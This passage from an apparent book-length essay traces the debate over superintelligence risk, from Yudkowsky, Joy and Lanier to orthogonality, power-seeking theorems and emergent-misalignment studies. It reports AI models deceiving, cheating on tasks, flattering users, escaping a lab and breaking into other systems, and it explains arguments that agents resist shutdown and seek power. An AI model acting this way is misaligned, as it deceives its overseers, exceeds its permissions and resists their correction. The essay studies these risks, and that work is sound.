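Some people who were hoping for a Singularity felt much the same. On a mailing list that day, Eugene Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was certainly a real person but that his project was not for real. Adrian Tymes, who had offered to help with the software, complained that he had been waiting many months for the notes he needed. Yudkowsky replied that the institute had only one full-time worker, who was busy with other things. He had tried to find a test case. When Ben Goertzel asked how to make his company's AI program, Webmind, friendly, Yudkowsky wrote him a paper with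 diagrams in about a week, but he said that Webmind "immediately died" after that.

### Was it too early to plan?

The serious argument behind the rudeness is that people can't do much to make a machine safe until they know roughly how it works, and nobody in 2001 knew how a superintelligence would work. Someone trying to prevent aeroplane crashes in 1800 might have written carefully about flapping wings, which aeroplanes don't use. *Creating Friendly AI* has this problem. Much of its technical detail is about how programmers should write a goal system, and the developers of today's leading models don't write one.

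Yudkowsky replied that some precautions took so little effort that they were worth taking anyway. His example was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s. It invented rules of thumb, including rules for improving its other rules, and *The Plan to Singularity* describes it as the best existing example of a seed AI. In his treatise, Yudkowsky argues that Lenat took a "real (albeit tiny)" risk when he first switched it on. Nobody had ever run such a program, and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff, a rise to superintelligence within hours or weeks, happened to be impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the risk. By contrast, physicists on the Manhattan Project wrote a paper to check that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, although they allegedly put the chance at three in a million.

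McCullagh reported a much larger number. When a researcher started a program that he hoped would be AI-like, Yudkowsky saw a 5 per cent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. The program was apparently Eurisko, which Lenat built when Yudkowsky was a small child, so the 5 per cent was a later judgement about what somebody should have thought at the time.

It is still hard to defend. Five per cent is more than 16,000 times the figure for the atmosphere, and doesn't fit the word "tiny". If every new kind of AI program carried a 5 per cent chance of a Singularity, 14 of them would make one more likely than not, and researchers had tried plenty of new kinds by 2001. A much smaller chance could still justify a precaution that took little effort, such as the one Yudkowsky proposed.

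Yudkowsky proposed a counter for any program that improves itself. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it should alert the programmers and stop once it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. It should check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. In a gentler version, the program stops improving itself at 50,000 and shuts down only if the total still reaches 51,000. Yudkowsky thought this would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. The counter would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements, and a more advanced program might remove it, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. But it would also warn programmers that an ordinary program was changing beyond recognition overnight, so it would be useful even without a takeoff.

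Whether it is sensible to wait for running code depends mostly on how much time passes between the first worrying program and a dangerous one. If it is ten years, researchers can wait and study the real thing, which is usually better than studying an imaginary one, but if it is a few hours, they will start too late. (See "Would there be time to notice and correct a mistake?") The sceptic's position has held up fairly well so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers have since had four years to work on safety with capable systems available to study. However, they could build on earlier work. One of the main methods for making chatbots helpful, training them on people's judgements of their behaviour, comes partly from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Several of them were already worried about much more powerful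 AI, and they tested the method on simulated robots and video games.

Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but credited him with starting an invaluable debate. Karin pointed out that ordinary computing already raised difficult questions, such as whether parents should be able to have identity chips put in small children, as vets were doing with pets. He thought engineers had a professional duty to consider such questions, and that if they left the future to politicians and pundits, they would deserve the result.

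### The forecasts and what happened

The enthusiasts were easy to dismiss because of the dates they gave. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky meant these as deadlines for getting ahead of nanotechnology, not as the most likely dates, but he also warned that supporters couldn't count on having until 2020. McCullagh quoted him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if the next day were "the Final Dawn", the last sunrise before something turned the Earth and the Sun into computers. Tymes thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky's handling of the sudden publicity would determine whether a friendly Singularity came in about 2005 to 2010 or an unfriendly one came in 2030 or later.

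Vinge and Joy gave later dates. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. Joy expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, but Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and one of the best-known sceptics, describes him in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) as accepting that autonomous machines might arrive by 2020.

There is no superintelligence in December 2026, but these dates look much more reasonable than they did ten years ago. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A superintelligence would fail at far fewer of them. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent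 at writing the code that serves models to users.

Shane Legg of DeepMind provisionally gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (November 2026). By this he means a machine with roughly the mental abilities of an ordinary person, which is less than Vinge had in mind. Vinge could still be right, but only if the remaining steps are quick.

Sceptics were mostly accurate about the machines of their own time. Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT and built humanoid robots, wrote in *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (2000) that these robots couldn't tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board, were less dexterous than a one-year-old and failed when someone asked about anything outside their programming. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid went further in *A Response to Bill Joy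 and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense and language of a five-year-old.

This was a fair description of what machines could do, but it was a poor guide to how long progress would take. In 2012 a neural network easily won the main competition for recognising objects in photographs, and ten years later anyone with an internet connection could hold a conversation with a machine. The methods that worked needed so much data and computing power that they had looked unpromising until both were available. Robots' bodies have improved more slowly. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at various tasks.

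MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000) describes a talk in which Brooks compared robots to the computers of the late 1970s and said that people were "probably completely wrong" about how they would use robots in 20 years. That uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident that robots won't be dangerous.

Brooks (2000), in *People are Morphing into Machines*, said that robots would never decide people were useless and take over, because he expected people to merge with machines before that could happen and stay a step ahead of the pure robots. This is a version of Kurzweil's view and has the same problem of timing. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Brooks was still sceptical about humanoid robots at 70, while investors were putting billions into machines that would supposedly do everything a person can.

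In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had worked in AI, gave a more general reason to distrust the dates. He borrowed Drexler's distinction between engineering, which people can predict fairly safely, and new science, which they can't. He thought building intelligence would require new science. He also argued that if people ever understood intelligence well enough to build it, they would understand it well enough to make themselves more intelligent.

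Both arguments assume that people have to understand how a capable system works before they can build one. Developers found that they could get more capable systems by training larger networks on more data, without much idea of how these worked. This made progress somewhat more predictable, as it is in engineering, but it didn't give people the insight that was supposed to help them keep up with the machines.

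### Would friendliness be easy once machines were intelligent?

Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave McCullagh a more considered reason not to worry. He thought making a machine even reasonably intelligent would be so difficult that making it friendly would be relatively simple.

Yudkowsky partly agreed with Halevy in 2001, when he expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort. They disagreed more about when to do the work. Halevy thought it could wait, while Yudkowsky thought a machine with bad goals might not let anybody do it later.

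Halevy's view is most plausible if the hard part of friendliness is explaining to a machine what people want. An intelligent machine can work out what somebody means without needing a rule for every case. Language models support him here. They can tell that a request for a proof is not a request to dismantle the solar system, and nobody had to program this in. The remaining question is how reliably developers can make a machine act on this knowledge.

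They had mixed success in 2026. In September OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. (Alignment is the usual modern word for making an AI's behaviour and goals match what people intend.) The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

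This is reasonably good news for Halevy. The tests caught a problem, the company abandoned a release, and a better-behaved model came out about seven weeks after the news. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on their tasks in 25 scenarios (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent.

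Other models did far worse. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Perhaps their developers didn't know how to do better or had other priorities. One of Google's two models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, which suggests that priorities, cost or timing matter. If so, many of the machines people use could lack friendliness even if it is fairly easy to achieve for a developer who puts in the effort.

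Even 0.8 per cent would be too high for a system that could do irreversible harm. An agent that cheated at this rate in real work would do so about 8,000 times in a million tasks. The real rate could be higher or lower, since the scenarios aren't a random sample of what people ask agents to do. Nearly all these cases would be harmless today, because the agents can't do much and people can correct them, but Yudkowsky's argument was about a machine that people could no longer correct.

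Developers also have to rely heavily on tests of behaviour because they can't read a model's goals directly. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating parts of a model's internal activity into ordinary language is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on this, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Halevy expected friendliness to be simple by the time machines were intelligent, but machines can now do research mathematics and their developers still can't properly check their goals.

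### Symbols without understanding

The philosopher John Searle, who was also in the hotel bar where Kurzweil alarmed Joy, had a more fundamental objection. He said Kurzweil's forecast couldn't come true because robots couldn't be conscious.

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and copies out other shapes as the book directs. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and that this can't be enough for understanding, however good its answers are.

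One common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Brooks took the opposite view. He thought people are machines made of molecules, so it must in principle be possible to build other machines that want things and feel emotions, if people are clever enough.

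Whether a machine could be dangerous doesn't depend on whether it really understands anything. In Searle's Chinese room example, the room gives the same answers as someone who understands Chinese. If those answers were instructions for making a poison, they would work equally well. A chess program can beat you even if it has no idea what chess is and no desire to win.

Searle did think his argument bore on the danger. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review that discussed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, and that people therefore needn't fear that they will rise up and kill us. This would be a good reply to somebody who feared that machines would become malicious. The argument about the paperclip machine needs much less. It needs a system that selects actions according to how many paperclips they lead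 to, and Searle gives no reason why symbol manipulation couldn't do that. When AI agents escaped from OpenAI in 2026 and broke into other companies' systems, the victims had the same problem whether or not the agents understood what they were doing. (For experiments on what models seem to want, see "Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people?")

The objection would matter if it claimed that a machine without understanding will always fail in situations its makers didn't foresee, and so can never carry out a long plan against intelligent opponents. The Chinese room doesn't support that prediction about behaviour, because the room never fails. The prediction looked good in 2000, when Brooks's robots were helpless outside their programming, but it looks much worse now.

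Searle's argument matters more for the plan to merge with machines. If he is right, a person who gradually replaced their brain with computers might behave exactly as before while their experience faded.

### Lanier's bad software

Lanier's main argument about superintelligence was that hardware was improving exponentially and software was not. He also doubted that computers could be conscious, and Brooks called him "a closet Searlean" in September 2000, according to *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). But Lanier asked readers to judge his main argument separately from that doubt.

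Lanier gave the example of indexing the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier, the job had taken about an hour. By 2000 he had a vastly faster machine, but it took all night, because he had far more files, many computing problems become more than twice as hard when they double in size, and his disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. He also argued that programmers spend much of their time working around old code, and that large programs are brittle, breaking where other things would bend. He joked that if superintelligent robots were ever about to consume humanity, a Windows crash would probably save us.

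Someone would have to write the software that started the intelligence explosion, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. He thought believers avoided this difficulty by assuming that software would somehow evolve by itself. In his description of his colleagues' fantasy, better hardware makes a neural network so large and fast that it has a moment of insight and rewrites its own operating system. After more than a decade of work on evolving programs, researchers had some impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general.

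Apart from the operating system, this is close to what happened. Developers did get new abilities by making neural networks much larger, and these networks now write software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Lanier had expected that if hardware kept improving for another 20 or 30 years, almost everyone alive would be occupied with looking after computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". He was right to ask whether bad software was just human error or part of the nature of software, but he didn't foresee that people could get useful programs by training them instead of writing the rules.

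The brittleness of software isn't much of a defence against a dangerous machine either. A flawed program may crash before it does any harm, but flaws in other programs also let intruders in.

Some of Lanier's other worries have held up better. He noticed that Americans borrowed money they didn't need because it improved their credit scores. He thought they were making themselves stupid so that a simple program would seem clever. He argued that a machine could pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, because the person had become less intelligent. *Artificial Stupidity*, Cave's profile of Lanier, summed up his position as computers being too dumb to take over the world. But people can hand decisions to a dumb machine, and they may do so more readily if they believe it is intelligent.

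Kurzweil complained that whenever AI achieved something, critics stopped calling it AI and pointed to something else it hadn't achieved. He had a point, but each achievement, most obviously chess, also turned out to need less general intelligence than many people had expected.

### Society as a brake

Brown and Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his argument. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light people's homes, and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) blame such forecasts on tunnel vision. Forecasters extrapolated from the technology alone and missed the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and rival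 energy companies, as well as the technical problems.

Genetically modified food was a newer example. It had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, and then consumers and governments resisted it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions after it got into other people's crops. Brown and Duguid expected similar resistance to anything that really threatened people. They also thought that futurists counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy had called it only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, and they had grave doubts about that step. (They had further doubts about self-copying machines. See "Could it gain physical power through nanotechnology or some unforeseen means?")

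Their nuclear example is less reassuring if it includes weapons. The same society that stopped at about 100 power stations helped build a world stockpile of roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. Protest and regulation were much more effective against power stations, which were expensive and unpopular with people living nearby, than against weapons, which governments built because they thought their rivals would get ahead. AI has both strong commercial appeal and military uses.

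Brown and Duguid also argued that alarm can be useful even when it turns out to be wrong. Thomas Malthus calculated in 1798 that unchecked population could grow 256-fold by about 2000, while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold, and food kept up. Brown and Duguid suggest that warnings like his, including Joy's, help to prevent what they predict because people react to them. But if society avoids disasters partly because people take warnings seriously, its record of avoiding them is no reason to ignore the next warning. Exaggeration can also do harm, and they blame Malthus's ideas for the harsh treatment of the English poor.

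Brown and Duguid thought artificial life would remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it until machines could do things like join a debate, survive a committee meeting or "engineer a cartel". Machines have since made some progress toward the last of these. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models soon kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

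Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best modern version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

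They also argue that a paperclip machine would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something important, because an AI would first have to do well at less important things, and one that took its instructions absurdly literally would not. They expect people to keep control by the methods used for other hazardous technology, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

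This argument deals well with an obviously defective machine, but a more capable one might behave well as long as it needed people's approval. The argument also depends on people being as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). Dots can send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. The general public is evidently quicker to hand over control than hospitals and power companies are.

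Slow adoption matters most if the danger comes from AI spread throughout the economy. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine becomes dangerous while it is still with its makers, so it would not help much if customers took 20 years to reorganise their offices around it. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt their own products. To reassure someone worried about this scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that progress inside the laboratories will also be slow.

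### What AI researchers think now

Brown and Duguid report that experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings as zero on a scale from zero to five.

AI researchers no longer answer like this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Among those asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5 per cent. About two thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so many optimists still saw a substantial risk.

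These estimates are not very reliable. The researchers asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. That is higher than the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, though a single route can't be more likely than all of them together. Answers about dates also depended on the wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. They answered in 2023, when AI was much weaker than it is now.

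*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller and newer survey that may partly explain the disagreement. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the modern name for Yudkowsky's idea of convergent subgoals. Those who were least worried tended to know least about such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the argument, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

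## Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people?

The standard argument about a superintelligence's goals combines two claims. One is instrumental convergence, which only about a fifth of the experts in Field's survey had heard of. The other is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal (Bostrom's term for a supergoal). Someone who accepts both will expect a superintelligence to protect people only if its makers manage to give it a goal that includes doing so. Both claims are about possible machines, but researchers can now run experiments on the goals that real ones seem to have.

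### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom relied on this idea in 2003, when he described a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, but he didn't name the idea until later. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible mind. He allows a few exceptions. A very stupid machine might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

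Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This makes the thesis fairly easy to believe, since a program that finds good routes can find them to any destination. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute that. But the man could still be highly skilled at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

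An intelligent enough machine might work out that killing people is wrong, and some philosophers, such as Kant, think that anyone who understands this has a motive not to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so a machine could know right from wrong and not care. Bostrom's thesis withstands this objection if Hume is right, but it doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. Its makers might also design it so differently from a human mind that it pursues a goal without having anything we would call a belief or a desire.

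A Kantian could object that a machine with no grasp of morality isn't a superintelligence, because a superintelligence surpasses people in moral thinking too. This is mostly an objection to the label, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except ethics would still be dangerous.

The thesis is only about what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people switch from this modest claim to a much stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair, because showing that a superintelligence could have hostile goals doesn't show that it is likely to have them. Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

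He did think that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than humane ones, and that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to make than one that values human welfare. This was reasonable if programmers were going to write the goals themselves. Now that developers train language models on human writing, it looks doubtful.

### Can a machine question its own goal?

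Two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology object to the way the argument uses the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligence could escape human control and that intelligence can go with any goal. But they think the word means something different in each claim, so that nobody can combine them. A machine that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, like ours but more of it. A machine that could have any goal at all has only instrumental intelligence, which means that it looks for ways to reach a given goal and never questions it. (In the same way, "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" don't show that rivers hold money.)

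They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program whose only goal is to win. In the standard argument, it could work out that it can't win if it's turned off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently couldn't work out that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, or that some things matter more than Go.

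Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. Today's game-playing programs don't threaten anyone because they consider nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon argue that a program that could look far enough beyond the game to consider its electricity supply should be able to look a little further and ask whether winning at Go is worth pursuing. People often ask this about their own games, as when an adult decides to let a child win.

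This objection is weak because its list of thoughts mixes predictions with judgements. "Stabbing people hurts them" is a prediction, which AlphaGo+++ would surely get right. "So I should avoid it" is a judgement. The program might understand that judgement too, and could perhaps write a good essay defending it, without choosing its moves any differently. It needs some standard to decide whether Go is worth the trouble, and if its only standard is winning at Go, it will decide that Go is worthwhile. The adult who loses on purpose has other standards, such as affection for the child.

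Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply, that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, and say it needs its own defence. They are right that nobody should take it for granted. Training that enables a machine to think about anything might also give it many competing concerns, as people have, and such a machine could well revise its goals.

A superintelligence that revised its goals might not revise them in people's favour. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, and that a superintelligence might come to accept them. They don't advocate extinction, and they add that it might not involve harming anybody. They also think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, and that the existential risk is worth investigating because they may be wrong.

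### From convergent subgoals to "basic drives"

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, Bostrom suggests several ways to predict what it would do. People might know what goal its designers gave it. If the designers made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. People could also look for subgoals that serve nearly any final goal, as Yudkowsky had already begun to do in 2001.

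Stephen Omohundro, an American AI researcher, made the idea much better known in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. All of these would help it play more and better chess. He called such tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

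Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps with almost any goal a person might have, since it keeps them out of trouble, but it would be odd to say that people have a drive to do it. His own list of goals that are useful for almost any other goal is staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

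He also describes exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. A person who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child in a way they don't yet. Greater intelligence isn't always useful either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also decide not to seek more resources if it would have to use up a lot of what it already has to get them.

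A limited goal isn't automatically safe, as Bostrom shows with the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it checks. It could then check again, and build more equipment to check more thoroughly. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action serves its goal better, it never stops. But the example depends on checking having no downside. A machine would soon stop if its goal included even a slight penalty for using resources, or required only 99.9 per cent certainty.

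### The power-seeking theorem

The lists by Omohundro and Bostrom depend on plausible examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the examples with a proof. They consider a machine that always makes the best possible choices for some goal, and ask what it would do under most goals. A very small world shows the main idea:

```
start --- left ---> A (somebody has switched the machine off)
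      |
      --- right --> second choice ---> B
                                  |
                                  ---> C
```

Suppose the machine cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to rank the outcomes:

| Ranking, best outcome first | Machine's first move |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | left |
| A, C, B | left |
| B, A, C | right |
| B, C, A | right |
| C, A, B | right |
| C, B, A | right |

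The machine goes right under four of the six rankings because its favourite outcome is on the right in those four. It doesn't value survival in itself under any of the six. If going right led to 99 outcomes instead of two, the machine would go right under 99 per cent of the rankings.

The proof starts with any goal that makes left the best move and swaps the scores of A and B, which makes right the best move. Every goal that makes left best therefore has a partner that makes right best, so the goals that make left best can never be in the majority.

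Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do on average across many goals. If each outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, a machine that must accept A gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose between B and C gets 2/3. Going right gives the machine that choice, and so more power in this sense.

The result holds only if the agent looks beyond its next step. Otherwise, if the scores are random, it is as likely to go left as right. The result also holds in larger worlds, such as a Pac-Man maze. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is therefore the better choice for most goals, even though most of them have nothing to do with Pac-Man's usual score.

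Turner and colleagues conclude from this that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They acknowledge gaps between the proof and this conclusion. The proof covers only agents that make perfect decisions in a finite world they can see completely, and real systems are rarely perfect. It also doesn't establish when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

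The biggest gap in the argument is its reliance on "most". The proof counts every rearrangement of the scores equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they can reliably train a machine to rank A first whenever its operators want to switch it off, it doesn't matter that four of the six rankings favour going right.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem beyond perfect planners to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected value of the outcomes. This addresses one of the gaps, but not the one between a random goal and a trained one.

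In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines Bostrom's whole list of convergent subgoals by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards gaining resources or the other subgoals on the list. An agent whose desires cover every detail of the world is as likely to want iron left in the ground as to want it mined. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

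Another philosopher, David Thorstad, makes a related criticism in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024). The theorems are about having more options open, which is far less than disempowering humanity. A student who takes mathematics to keep her options open gains power in the theorems' sense without taking any from anyone else.

These criticisms are good, and the theorem is weak evidence about any particular AI. But random goals aren't realistic either. Companies train agents to write software, win customers and make money, and more computers and cash nearly always help with goals like these. Whether that is dangerous depends on what else the agent cares about, such as obeying the law or leaving people alone. We can't settle this with mathematics about random goals, so the important question is what AIs learn to want in training.

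### Hibbard's happy faces

In a 2001 column called "Super-intelligent Machines", Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into a much more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they weren't.

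Yudkowsky attacked the idea in a chapter on AI risk that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. He argued that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Every picture in the training set would fit both the rule "make people happy" and the rule "make things with this shape", so the machine couldn't tell from the pictures which rule its makers meant.

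Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build something that recognised happiness better than people do. Such a recogniser, he said, would certainly not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person, since no human would. Yudkowsky thought this didn't address the problem. He argued that however well the recogniser worked on ordinary faces, a superintelligence would search every possible arrangement of matter for whatever scored highest, and that this could easily be something nobody had thought to include in the training set.

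Hibbard was right about recognition. Current AI models can easily tell a person from a drawing of one, and would understand why the drawing doesn't count. But Yudkowsky was right that training can teach a machine the wrong rule. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

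A version of Hibbard's proposal is now ordinary practice. Developers train a model to predict which answers people will approve of, then use its predictions to reward a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery is a very mild equivalent of the smiley faces, since it earns approval without doing people much good. OpenAI could also reverse its update, which nobody could do with Yudkowsky's superintelligence.

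Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI in 2003 and a later theory of the institute's in 2005, but the two sides eventually became friendlier. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of Hibbard's writings, includes a September 2012 note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". That December, his paper "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" won a safety prize from the institute, and he became one of its research associates.

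### Bad advice and broad malice

Researchers can measure a model's statements more easily than its goals. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it about other subjects. It gave malicious answers to a set of selected questions about a fifth of the time, sometimes claiming that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests were for flawed code to use in a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the sort of character who would provide insecure code without a warning.

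Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found that other bad answers had the same effect. They wrote questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. One copy was trained only on bad advice about cars. When a user said they needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions didn't turn malicious.

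The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues gave the model no bad answers to copy. They had a reasoning model write its own answers, and a grader gave higher scores to inaccurate ones. The scores contain very little information, so the researchers suspect that the malicious character was already in the model and training only had to bring it out.

They found further evidence for this by splitting the network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every malicious model they examined. Increasing it in the ordinary GPT-4o led to malicious answers, and reducing it in the malicious copies improved their behavior. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

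So narrow training can change a model's behaviour much more broadly than anyone intended, which supports the claim that makers could fail to give a machine the goals they want. But the result is very unlike the paperclip machine. The model's training text included an enormous number of stories about villains, and it has begun to sound like a villain. That is closer to the spiteful machine in films, which Yudkowsky thought would appear only if something gave it human motives.

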